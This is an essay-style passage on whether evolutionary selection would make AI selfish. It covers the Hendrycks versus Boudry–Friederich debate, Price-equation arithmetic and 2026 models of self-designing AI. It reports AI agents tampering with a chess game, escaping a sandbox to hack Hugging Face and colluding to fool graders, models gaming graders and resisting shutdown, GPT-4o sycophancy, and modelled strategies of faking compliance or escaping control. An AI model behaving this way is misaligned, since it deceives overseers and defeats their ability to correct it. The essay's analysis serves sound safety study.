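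Now suppose regulators catch and delete some of the lax AIs before anyone copies them. If they catch one in ten, lax AIs leave 1.08 copies on average and still spread. If they catch one in five, the average falls to 0.96 and lax AIs become rarer. The Price equation holds in both cases. It describes what happens once we know which traits go with being copied, so Hendrycks needs separate evidence that those traits are selfish.

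Hendrycks suggests several traits that selection might favor. An AI can spread by being useful or by merely appearing useful. An AI that a company can't easily remove will outlast one that it can. People may also hesitate to delete an AI that charms them or begs them not to. Hendrycks thinks competition has already made developers give up safety for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is much stronger and can also learn other games, but its reasoning is harder to follow. This is good evidence that people will trade transparency for performance, though an opaque program isn't necessarily selfish.

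Hendrycks then considers what makes animals help each other. One mechanism is an exchange of favors, but people seldom trade favors with ravens, and a far more capable AI might have as little to gain from people. Another is kinship. Biologists summarize it in Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favors helping a relative if

*rb* > *c*,

where *r* is how closely related the two are, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper. For an exact copy, *r* is 1, so an AI that helped its copies would spread whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. For a human, *r* would be close to zero. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion that kinship would make AIs favor each other over people is correct.

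He also doubts that very intelligent AIs would become moral by themselves. That would require moral truths that reason can discover and that are good for humans, and AIs that act on them.

The point about exchanging favors applies only to AIs that no longer need people to supply electricity, make chips or repair machines. The assistants in Hendrycks's story are far from that, and people decide which of them get copied. His argument therefore depends on human choices doing little to limit selfishness before then.

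### Breeding as the better comparison

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfishness likely. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which represents each population as a point in a "Darwinian space". Each axis is one respect in which populations can be more or less Darwinian. Typical cases of natural selection lie together in one corner. Empires are some way from that corner because they can grow and outcompete others without producing clear offspring. The cells of a growing body are also some way from it, because they multiply at different rates for reasons that may have little to do with how well each cell is built.

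AI development differs from the typical case in several ways:

| Feature | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often large changes that engineers design |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From predecessors, rivals and older designs |
| Copying | Very accurate, with a few errors | Can be perfect, so variation may need another source |
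| What determines success | Survival and reproduction, with nobody choosing | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

The last row matters most to Boudry and Friederich. They accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions also cover breeding, but the tendency towards selfishness is a finding about blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. By contrast, people have bred many dogs for meekness, and a dog that attacks someone is likely to be put down.

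A breeding experiment in Siberia shows how fast selection for docility can work. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness alone. According to Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him, 18 percent of the pups in the tenth generation were in the tamest class, meaning they whimpered for attention and licked people like dogs. By the twentieth generation the share was 35 percent.

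Hendrycks anticipated and rejected the distinction between breeding and natural selection. He argues that people who breed AI have little freedom, because a company that puts safety first will lose to one that doesn't. He counts breeding an AI to be more competitive as natural selection. The disagreement is then about what markets reward rather than about definitions.

Boudry and Friederich reply that fierce competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had expected competition to wear down its standards. In a summary of the paper, Boudry extends the point to rival governments, arguing that a country may want killer robots but won't want robots that turn on their makers.

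Aviation is a favorable example because crashes are public and the customers are on board. If an AI deceives a regulator on its owner's behalf, the owner benefits and someone else is harmed. Customers may well prefer the less scrupulous product in such cases, so liability laws have to provide the incentive that fear of crashing provides for airlines.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from aircraft and reactors in two other ways. It has far more uses, so regulators can't list every way it might fail, and its inner workings are largely opaque. They reply that breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history and still produced tame animals, though their crops were sometimes poisonous. The Lenape potato, which American breeders released in 1967 because it made excellent chips, contained so much natural toxin that farmers had to stop growing it.

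Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about feral AI. If AIs reproduced without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations, both would expect them to strive for dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry says Hendrycks's paper made him take evolutionary scenarios more seriously. Friederich, who had been the more worried of the two, now worries less about evolution and more about other dangers.

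### The exchange in PNAS

In their April 2026 paper on evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry find the comparison with farm animals much less comforting than Boudry and Friederich do. Breeders wanted thicker fur, sweeter beets or more milk, none of which helps an animal escape. Developers want AI to be more intelligent, and intelligence is what lets people control animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, says in a summary that breeding made animals easier to control over thousands of years, but breeding AI for intelligence may make it harder to control.

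Working dogs are a partial exception. Shepherds bred border collies for skill with sheep, but a collie that ignores its shepherd is bad at the job, so breeding for skill also meant breeding for obedience. The same may be true of an AI assistant that works closely with its user, but it is less likely for an AI that runs a business for months while its owner looks only at the profits.

Müller and colleagues also object that models anyone can copy and alter have no central breeder. Boudry insists that this is still breeding. He also argues that users' differing tastes should push AI in many directions, as breeders' tastes did with dogs, and make a single selfish type less likely. That argument works for traits on which tastes differ, but less well for traits that help an AI under almost any owner, such as seeming useful or being inconvenient to remove.

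Müller and colleagues' third objection is that later users may undo a company's selection for docility. Social platforms may favor AI that keeps people engaged, and criminals may favor AI that gets past filters. Boudry agrees that this could do harm, but compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes, which still serves human purposes. He is right that this isn't blind selection, but the distinction matters little to someone who has to deal with an aggressive AI.

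Boudry sent PNAS a short version of his case, and Müller and colleagues replied in July 2026. They argued that tests of complex AI can examine only its behavior, so they will miss rare catastrophic failures. A simple calculation supports this argument. If a model fails badly once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 cases has about a 90 percent chance of finding no such failure. Over 100 million uses, it would fail badly about 1,000 times. Müller and colleagues also pointed to the tests in which AI systems had copied themselves.

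In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry conceded that testing behavior without understanding its causes is risky, but said breeders had always worked this way. He also endorsed a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree more on policy than on theory, though they still disagree about how near the danger is.

Müller and colleagues asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry answered that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history in wild hosts, while every AI so far has been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant people had known the routes by which such a virus could emerge and could have restricted them. So this part of the dispute is about whether to act on a foreseeable danger, and it leaves open how soon wild AI might appear.

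Rana and Singh suggest it is more useful to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check whether a system can create new instances of itself, pass on memories or code, vary what it passes on, face pressure that favors certain variants, and reach outside resources such as cloud servers. Some present agents already do several of these things in limited settings, but no known population of capable AIs does all of them for many generations without people. The requirement is old. In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a scientist recalls Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg trying to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. He thought this impossible unless computers could replicate entirely without human intervention and keep getting better at it.

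Boudry doubts that AI would end humanity even if it went feral, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and computer viruses have never permanently defeated their opponents. But there are worrying exceptions. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues linked the chytrid fungus, which people spread around the world through trade in amphibians, to the decline of about 500 amphibian species and the probable extinction of 90. Many of those species had never been exposed to the fungus before. Feral AI would likewise be new to everyone, and Müller and colleagues note that it wouldn't need to be smarter than people to do harm. The rabies virus manipulates the behavior of mammals without having any intelligence.

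### Chess programs and general agents

Boudry's favorite evidence that intelligence doesn't make machines unruly is chess programs. Engineers have selected them for strength for decades, and they now beat every grandmaster but are as easy to switch off as ever. This counts against the idea that skill alone makes a machine want to survive. It also shows that Omohundro's robot was a poor example, at least if it was an ordinary chess program.

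But an ordinary chess program can't represent the switch or do anything about it, because it deals only with the chessboard. It does pursue useful means within the game. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in "Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" (2022) that AlphaZero's network had learned to represent which side had the more valuable pieces, although nobody had given it values for the pieces. Having more pieces improves a player's chance of winning in most positions. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it is harmless because the program can only move pieces.

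A language-model agent playing chess has more options than AlphaZero had. In "Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models" (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues asked such agents to win against a very strong chess program. Some tampered with the game, for instance by overwriting the file that stored the position. AlphaZero had not become harder to control as it got better at chess, but a model with general skills and access to the computer found a way to win that its users hadn't intended.

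That agent wasn't trying to survive, and Boudry could say it had only a narrow goal someone had given it. He thinks language models want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them and will sit idle forever if nobody asks them anything. A reader of his essay objected that agents now pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this period doubles roughly every seven months. Another reader described an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. All this suggests that chess programs are a poor guide to systems that can act on the world that contains their own switches, though none of it requires a lasting desire.

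### Docility and its appearance

Boudry believes that the market is currently breeding AI to be the opposite of selfish, since customers want helpful products and companies retrain models that misbehave. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o partly supports him. In April 2025 an update made the model so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that people who tested the update before release had seemed to like it. Selection by users had favored an AI that pleased them over one that was honest, and the company corrected this once the fault became obvious.

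GPT-4o benefited from a trait that Hendrycks had listed as selfish, the ability to make people attached to it. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had become attached to it protested. The company quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. The model lasted longer because people were fond of it, as a dog breed might, and not because it had schemed to survive.

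Faults that nobody notices are a harder problem. An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide any selfish motives until it was safe to act on them. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is circular, because an AI would already have to be selfish to have a reason to hide its motives. They add that in a Darwinian version of the argument, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this.

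The digital organisms that evolved to look slow in Charles Ofria's tests are a counterexample to the charge of circularity. The tests penalized fast replication and the main environment rewarded it, which produced the behavior even though the organisms had no motives to hide. For AI, the corresponding pressures would be safety tests that penalize rule-breaking and a market that rewards the profits from it.

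In the example of strict and lax AIs, the lax ones spread as long as regulators catch fewer than one in six. A lax variant that could detect when it was being watched would be caught less often, so selection would favor it over lax AIs that couldn't. Experiments with OpenAI's o3 suggest that something like this is possible. Late in its training, the model kept or broke a promise depending largely on what it predicted the grader would reward. Belyaev's foxes couldn't have passed his test this way, because a fox doesn't know that licking a hand will determine whether it breeds.

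Boudry and Friederich are still right that the outcome depends on the selectors. Ofria's organisms could no longer cheat once he tracked them in their normal environment. Similarly, the market will select for real docility to the extent that someone checks how AIs behave in ordinary use and withdraws those that behave badly.

### What "selfish" means for a program

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "selfish". In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks and colleagues define selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense, even if it has no concept of humans. Power looms were selfish by the same standard when they spread at the expense of hand weavers. Yet Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", which is a claim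 about what they want. He criticizes others for assuming too much about AI's intentions, but he makes a similar assumption here.

Boudry and Friederich call an AI selfish only if its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals. Boudry has since argued that a deceptive language model has no "locus of interest", meaning that its future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds. A moth with false eyes on its wings does have a stake in its deception, through its genes, although it understands nothing. The distinction is helpful, but he overstates it. Developers keep and imitate the models that users like, so a model that wins approval with comforting falsehoods can influence its successors.

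Four cases show how far the meanings can come apart:

| Case | Spreads at others' expense | Acts to keep itself going | Wants to survive for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power loom | Yes | No | No |
| Computer virus that disables antivirus software | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language model that sabotages a shutdown to finish a task | No | Yes | No good evidence |
| HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* | No | Yes | Apparently |

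In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (2026), Boudry allows that HAL may only be acting as if it wants to survive when it begs for its life. The harm to the astronauts HAL has already killed is the same either way, but whether the desire is real matters for predicting what a machine will do next.

Hendrycks himself points out that selection doesn't always favor self-preservation. A worker bee dies when it stings an intruder, but the sting protects relatives in the hive that share many of its genes. Wild AIs might likewise sacrifice single copies freely and defend the lineage, so a person who switched one off would learn little about how the rest would respond.

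A model that resists shutdown only to finish a task should stop resisting once the task is done, or once its instructions make accepting shutdown part of the task. Wording affected resistance in Schlatter and colleagues' experiments, which fits this explanation better than a fixed urge to survive. A lineage that had spent many generations escaping deletion would probably resist shutdown whatever its task was and however the task was worded.

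## What happens when AI systems design their successors

Arguments that selection would make AI selfish mostly assume that offspring resemble their parents. That assumption becomes doubtful if an AI designs the next version, because it may build something very different from itself. Current systems only partly design their successors. For example, AIDE², an AI research agent, rewrites its own code, but *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that the outer program that improves it stayed fixed during its main run. According to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), many current systems make lasting changes to themselves without necessarily changing the procedure that produces those changes.

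Two mathematical models from 2026 describe what could happen as AI takes over more of the design work. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) asks which designs win in the long run. Lo and Zhao ask how fast a population adapts and what happens when it adapts to the wrong thing.

### Why biological theory does not carry over

Mutations in DNA are mostly small and undirected, and later mutations can often reverse them. Most mutations that affect fitness reduce it, while selection increases it. In the standard model, the population settles into a steady mix of types.

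The type with the highest fitness doesn't always win. Suppose fitness depends on two traits, and one combination gives a fitness of 2, but fitness drops sharply with small departures from it. If a typical mutation is as large as this peak is wide, Harris's formula shows that a population there multiplies by only 0.76 per generation, because so many offspring miss the peak. On a peak ten times as wide, the population multiplies by 1.36 per generation, even if the maximum fitness is only 1.5. This effect is called "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

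These calculations assume that mutations are equally likely in either direction. An AI that designs its successor makes deliberate changes, possibly to the whole program at once, and its descendants will probably never return to the original design. We therefore have no reason to expect a steady mix.

### The Price equation with designed successors

One piece of the theory does carry over, because it assumes almost nothing about inheritance. Hendrycks used the Price equation in a short form that applies when copies are exactly like their originals. The full equation, which the chemist turned evolutionary theorist George Price published in the early 1970s, has a second term:

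Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*.

As before, *z* is a trait, *w* is the number of offspring and the first term is the effect of selection. The second term is the effect of transmission, which is the average difference between offspring and their parents, Δ*z*, with more weight given to parents with more offspring. The average trait changes by the sum of these two effects.

In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Frank (2012) explains that the equation's second term covers everything other than selection, and that the derivation doesn't require descendants to resemble their ancestors. The equation therefore still holds when an AI builds a successor from scratch.

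If half of the AIs in Hendrycks's argument are lax and leave 1.2 successors each, while the strict half leave 1, selection alone raises the lax share by 4.5 percentage points. But if one in ten of the successors that lax AIs design is strict, the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) / 1.1, or −5.5 percentage points. The lax share then falls from 50 to 49.1 percent, even though selection favors lax AIs.

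Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", from 1930, is the special case in which the trait is fitness itself and there is no mutation. The second term then disappears. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so

Δ*w̄* = Var(*w*) / *w̄*.

Fisher's theorem implies that average fitness can't fall, because a variance is never negative. In the example, average fitness would rise from 1.1 to 1.109 if every successor were like its parent, but with the one-in-ten design change it falls to 1.098. Fisher considered his theorem exact and general, but *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) notes that it holds exactly only under very restricted assumptions.

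Some critics have compared the Price equation to a footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts that the equation is an identity and not a prediction, but replies that a child learning football needs to know that goals decide the game. The equation similarly shows what a forecast of AI evolution has to include. A forecast that considers only which variants get copied leaves out the second term, which measures how successors differ from their predecessors. That term could easily be the larger one when AIs redesign their successors.

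### Harris's tree of programs

Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, represents every possible program as a point on an infinite branching tree. Branches lead from each program to the successors it might design, and each branch has a probability that depends on the program's code. People control a program's fitness, which is the amount of computing resources they give its descendants. The tree has no loops, so no program designs one of its ancestors. There is plenty of room for new designs, since the number of different programs that fit in a terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, although nearly all of these programs would crash or do nothing.

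This is a model of bred AI, because people decide which programs reproduce. The mathematics would be the same if an open environment determined each program's fitness, as long as that fitness stayed fixed.

A program's own fitness can be a poor guide to how its descendants will do. Harris therefore defines the lineage exponent. Let *Z*(*s*) be the size of a program's line after *s* generations, starting from one unit. The exponent is

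*g* = lim *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* goes to infinity,

when this limit exists. It is the factor by which the line multiplies per generation, averaged over the very long run. The average is geometric, so a line whose mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of 2.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 1.2. The exponent is then 1.1 for A's line and 1.2 for B's. A's line is three times as large after one generation, but B's overtakes it after 14. Someone who compared only the fitness of A and B themselves would choose A, even though its line ends up smaller.

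A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. Harris gives the example of a tree in which every program has one better child and one worse. Fitness starts at 1, and the steps up or down are ½, then ¼, then ⅛ and so on. A line that always steps up approaches a fitness of 2. If a line's first step is down, its fitness can only approach 1, even if every later step is up, so its share of the population eventually shrinks to nothing.

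### When fitness falls and when it rises

Fitness does not necessarily increase over time. In the simplest tree, each program designs exactly one successor, and fitness could fall from 1 to ½ to ¼ and so on towards zero. Only one program is alive at a time, so the selection term in the Price equation is always zero and all the change comes from transmission.

An AI might design worse successors because it misjudges its own designs. A temporary loss can also be a step towards a later gain, as it was for the digital organisms that evolved the EQU operation. Selection needs alternatives to choose from, and self-design doesn't guarantee them, because it can produce just a single line of successors.

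Harris proves that fitness does rise under a condition called η-locking, which requires every program to have at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest value that its designs can reach.

For example, if this value is 2 and η is 0.1, the number of locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 grows by a factor of more than 1.9 per generation. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less grow by a factor of at most 1.9. Unlocked programs with a higher fitness lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the locked group, so the unlocked remainder grows by a factor of at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The locked group therefore takes over, and the same reasoning works for any other threshold below 2, such as 1.99.

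The drawback of this guarantee is that nearly the whole population ends up as copies that no longer design anything new. It also assumes that a locked copy keeps its fitness forever, but people would probably move computing resources away from an old model once they had new jobs for AI. A weaker condition requires only that each program have a chance η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. Harris can then guarantee only that long-run growth will be at least η times the best reachable fitness, which is 0.2 in the example.

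High average fitness would not make such a population safe either, because a single bad program might cause a catastrophe even if nearly all the others were close to maximum fitness. Harris shows that if fitness has no upper limit, a substantial share of useless programs can keep reappearing even under η-locking.

### When deceiving evaluators pays

Fitness in this model depends on what people reward, which may differ from what they want. Harris considers the case in which a program's fitness is the sum of two parts:

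*f* = *f*(usefulness) + *f*(deception).

Part of a program's fitness comes from real usefulness and part from success at deceiving the people who allocate resources. Suppose usefulness can contribute at most 1.5 and deception at most 0.3. Under η-locking, average fitness approaches the highest reachable total, 1.8. Usefulness can't supply more than 1.5 of that, so deception must supply almost 0.3. Selection therefore pushes both toward their maximums, even though nobody wanted deceptive programs.

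The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that deceptiveness doesn't affect how well a program designs useful successors, so the same program can rank highest on both. If deception took effort away from useful work, selection might favor less of it, or none. The second is that deception increases fitness on balance. Evaluators could make it reduce fitness by catching enough deceivers, as regulators could with lax AIs.

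Harris tentatively proposes allocating resources by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of by human judgment. This would remove the direct reward for charming or misleading an evaluator. He acknowledges that programs might still exploit flaws in the criteria, but argues that this would not specifically promote deceiving people.

That seems too hopeful, given what AI agents have done when an automatic system graded them. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 that gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tasks. The agents found a software registry they could all reach, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face. Independent investigators found that much of the activity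 aimed to understand, fool or tamper with the grading system, although some agents refused or held back.

Learning to cheat on an objective test can also lead a model to deceive people. The Anthropic models that learned to cheat on programming tests began to reason about how to appear safer than they were, though no human judge had rewarded them for that. Objective criteria for honesty or good judgment are also hard to write, so a program could lose these qualities and still keep all its resources. Harris's remedy would remove one source of selection for deception, but people would still have to check how the winning programs behave outside the test.

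### How fast each kind of evolution adapts

Harris's theorems describe where a population ends up after unlimited time. Lo and Zhao study speed, using the Brennan-Lo model, in which a lineage grows fastest if its members choose each action as often as that action succeeds. They call the logarithmic growth that a lineage loses per generation by choosing in other proportions its growth regret. This is the relative entropy between the probability *p* that action *a* succeeds and the share *f* of the lineage that chooses it:

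*R* = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

In their simulation, the probability that *a* succeeds suddenly changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already chooses *a* 60 percent of the time, and the rest still choose it 40 percent of the time. The growth regret of the majority is 0.081, so the rare lineage typically gains about 8 percent on it per generation. Lo and Zhao compare three ways in which the population can adapt:

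- In Darwinian evolution, each lineage keeps its behavior, and the population changes only as the better lineage spreads.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the majority also learns. Each generation closes 10 percent of the remaining gap and passes on the improvement, so its share choosing *a* goes from 40 to 42 percent, then to 43.8 percent.
- In agent-directed evolution, an agent first creates one or more variants of its behavior, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

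This is how many generations each took, on average, to reduce the population's growth regret to a given fraction of its starting value:

| Remaining regret | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Rough arithmetic explains most of the differences. Near the best behavior, regret is proportional to the square of the gap, so cutting regret to 1 percent of its starting value means closing nine tenths of the gap. A learner whose gap shrinks by 10 percent each generation does this in 22 generations, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. The Darwinian population depends on the spread of a lineage that starts at 1 in 10,000. With a logarithmic advantage of 0.081 per generation, that lineage takes about 114 generations to equal the majority and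 another 27 to reach nine tenths of the population.

The ranking doesn't always hold. Lamarckian evolution is sure to be faster in the long run only if learning closes more than about 7.8 percent of the gap per generation, and the simulation uses 10 percent, just above that threshold. With 1 percent, it takes 223 generations to reach the same target, longer than Darwinian evolution. The agent-directed figures also assume that every variant is an improvement and that only the size of the improvement is uncertain, whereas a real AI would often propose changes that made it worse. The simulation gives good reason to think that inherited learning and search can save a great deal of time, but its figures are not forecasts for any actual system.

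### Improving towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator a target that differs from the best behavior. The evaluator picks the variants closest to this target, and learning moves towards it too. They prove that, by the evaluator's measure, the agent improves exactly as fast in the long run as it would with a correct target. But its true growth regret never disappears, and creating more variants only gets the agent to the wrong behavior sooner.

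Suppose choosing *a* 60 percent of the time is best but the evaluator's target is 50 percent. After about six generations of search with one variant, the agent would have removed almost all the regret the evaluator can measure. Its true regret would settle at about 0.020 per generation, and further search would not reduce it. In Lo and Zhao's real example of search satisfying a faulty test, a Darwin Gödel Machine agent removed the markers used to detect faked tool use.

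In the model, the population can still recover because the number of offspring depends on actual success, not the evaluator's opinion. The rare lineage that already has the right behavior slowly outgrows the one that the evaluator misled. With an advantage of 0.020 and a starting frequency of 1 in 10,000, it would take roughly 460 generations to become equally common. If the evaluator's target were 58 percent, much closer to the truth, it would take about 11,000 generations. A smaller error does less harm per generation but lasts much longer, since halving the error makes correction take about four times as long.

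The recovery also requires that some lineage with the right behavior has survived, and that real results determine which lineages reproduce. If a company used the same faulty test both to guide the search and to decide which versions to keep, nothing in the process would correct the mistake.

Lo and Zhao treat the theorem as a warning about AI that drifts from what its developers intend. But the "right" behavior in the model is whatever makes a lineage grow fastest, which may not be what developers intend. People who breed AI can try to make the two match. In wild AI, selection on real outcomes would correct mistakes about what gets an AI copied, and the corrected behavior could be worse for people than the mistaken one.

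### What the models leave out

In Harris's tree, AIs don't communicate, form alliances or borrow each other's code, and they can't change how they design successors in response to their rivals or to people. The message board in the OpenAI evaluation shows how unrealistic these assumptions could be. If one line of AIs can pass a discovery to another, a line's success no longer depends only on its own designs, so the lineage exponent predicts less reliably which line will win.

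Lo and Zhao's comparison also omits communication, and it keeps the speed of learning, the reach of each variant and the evaluator's target fixed across generations. An AI that got better at improving itself, which is what people usually mean by recursive self-improvement, would break all these assumptions except perhaps the fixed target.

Neither model lets people and AIs adapt to each other. In a companion paper, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, make some of these responses part of the model. People there penalize AIs that seem to serve only themselves, by cutting the number of copies they can make, but misjudge one AI in ten. An AI can ignore people's wishes, comply at a cost of 10 percent of its growth, fake compliance at a cost of 15 percent, or escape human control at a cost of 20 percent. These are the growth factors, compared with an AI that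 bears no costs or penalties:

| Penalty | Ignores people | Complies | Fakes compliance | Escapes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Ignores people |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Complies |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Fakes compliance |

Real compliance is the most successful strategy only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Harsher penalties backfire because people sometimes punish honest AIs by mistake, while AIs that escape or fake compliance avoid punishment altogether. By the same formula, halving the error rate to 5 percent would remove the upper limit. Punishing accurately therefore matters more than punishing harshly, at least while faking compliance takes more effort than complying.

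Selection can also favor helpfulness without penalties. Suppose that some failure hits all the AIs of one lineage in 2 percent of generations, that only people can restore them, and that people restore only those that helped. If helping reduces an AI's growth by 5 percent in normal times, the fastest-growing lineage has 40 percent of its members helping, because those members can be restored after a failure. The benefit shrinks if AIs develop their own ability to recover, and it disappears once that ability reaches about 41 percent of what people can provide. Lo and Zhao present such thresholds as theoretical conditions because nobody can yet estimate the quantities behind them.

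### Goals that nobody designed

All these models track AIs' behavior without representing what they want. In the companion paper, Lo and Zhao define alignment by an AI's behavior and its effect on reproduction, not by its internal objectives. An AI that helps people in the model might value their welfare or only the repairs that follow, and an observer could not tell which from its behavior until the repairs stopped.

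In the models, an undesigned goal could still spread in two ways. The first is through the measure that determines which agents get copied. Brennan and colleagues show that selection favors whatever balance between finishing tasks and obeying rules the environment rewards. A closed test environment that rewards only finished tasks favors a lineage that always puts the task first. That lineage dies out as soon as the environment rewards obeying the rule instead. An agent that learned the rule from people can also unlearn it in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, although this takes longer if it had more experience with people first.

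The second way is through design alone, without selection. Suppose strict and lax AIs are equally successful, but strict ones design a lax successor 5 percent of the time, perhaps because a restriction is easy to leave out, while lax ones never put it back. An entirely strict population would become 64 percent lax after 20 generations. People who checked only which AIs were getting copied would never find an advantage for the lax ones.

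## What naturalistic views of intelligence imply about understanding and proof

Watching which AIs spread would not always reveal a dangerous change in their designs, so engineers could instead try to understand how an AI works or prove that it will behave well. George Dyson thinks neither is possible for true AI. In his naturalistic view, intelligence is a natural phenomenon, continuous with life, and we should study how it arises and behaves instead of relying on a formal definition. His essay *The Third Law* (2019), published six months before his talk on wild AI, concludes that "Provably 'good' AI is a myth."

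### Control that nobody wrote

Digital computing handles strings of separate symbols, such as bits, one step at a time, while analog computing handles quantities that vary continuously. Dyson's example is finding the middle of a road. A digital method is to measure the width to the nearest centimeter and halve the number. An analog method is to stretch a string across the road and fold it in half, which involves no numbers.

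Dyson thinks nature uses digital and analog computing for different jobs. Genes store and copy information in discrete units, so he regards the genetic system in a cell as a stored-program computer. Nervous systems, in his view, compute with continuous quantities, such as how often a nerve cell fires, and have no program. The structure of the network holds what they have learned about the world. They also learn to control their own behavior and, as far as they can, their surroundings.

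He argues that large networks of digital machines now do the same. Each machine runs ordinary code, but the network as a whole responds to the flow of bits much as a vacuum tube responds to a flow of electrons. For instance, a company might give drivers a live traffic map in exchange for their speed and location. Drivers avoid the jams they see on the map, so the map begins to steer the traffic.

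Suppose 900 cars an hour can take either of two roads. The first takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it, and the second takes 16 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars. If drivers keep switching to whichever road the map shows as faster, traffic settles at 500 cars on the first road and 400 on the second, because both then take 20 minutes. This happens without anyone choosing the split or writing it into the code.

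Dyson is right that control can arise this way, but a result that nobody wrote can still be easy to predict and change. Anyone who knows the map's rule and the roads can calculate the split, and the company that wrote the rule could replace it tomorrow.

### Noise and the missing program

In his talk, Dyson compared digital and analog computing to two kinds of infinity. The whole numbers are infinite but countable, while the points on a line (the continuum) are uncountable, and half a line has as many points as the whole. Dyson suggested that even the smallest analog system has the full power of the continuum, and that digital machines can never reach it however many transistors they have.

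The computer designer Danny Hillis replied that cutting an analog signal in half doubles the noise relative to the signal. Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist, added that reducing random fluctuations costs power in proportion. Real signals are therefore nothing like the perfect line of mathematics. Seth Lloyd, who works on quantum computing, pointed out that Claude Shannon had settled the matter in the 1940s, by showing how many bits a noisy continuous signal can carry. The formula is

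*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *C* is the maximum number of bits per second, *B* is the range of frequencies available and *S*/*N* is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second. By von Neumann's estimate, the brain's pulse code is precise to three decimal digits at best, and ten bits are enough to match that.

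Noise may even push continuous signals towards discrete ones. The psychologist Tom Griffiths described an experiment by Simon Kirby and colleagues in which people copied sounds made on slide whistles. As the sounds passed from person to person, they quickly turned into repeated, separate elements, much like the phonemes of a language.

Hillis concluded that analog circuits might be more efficient for some jobs but don't compute in a fundamentally different way. This defeats the argument from infinity, which Dyson hardly defended. When Hillis wondered whether Dyson was making too much of the distinction between analog and digital, Dyson answered that he definitely was.

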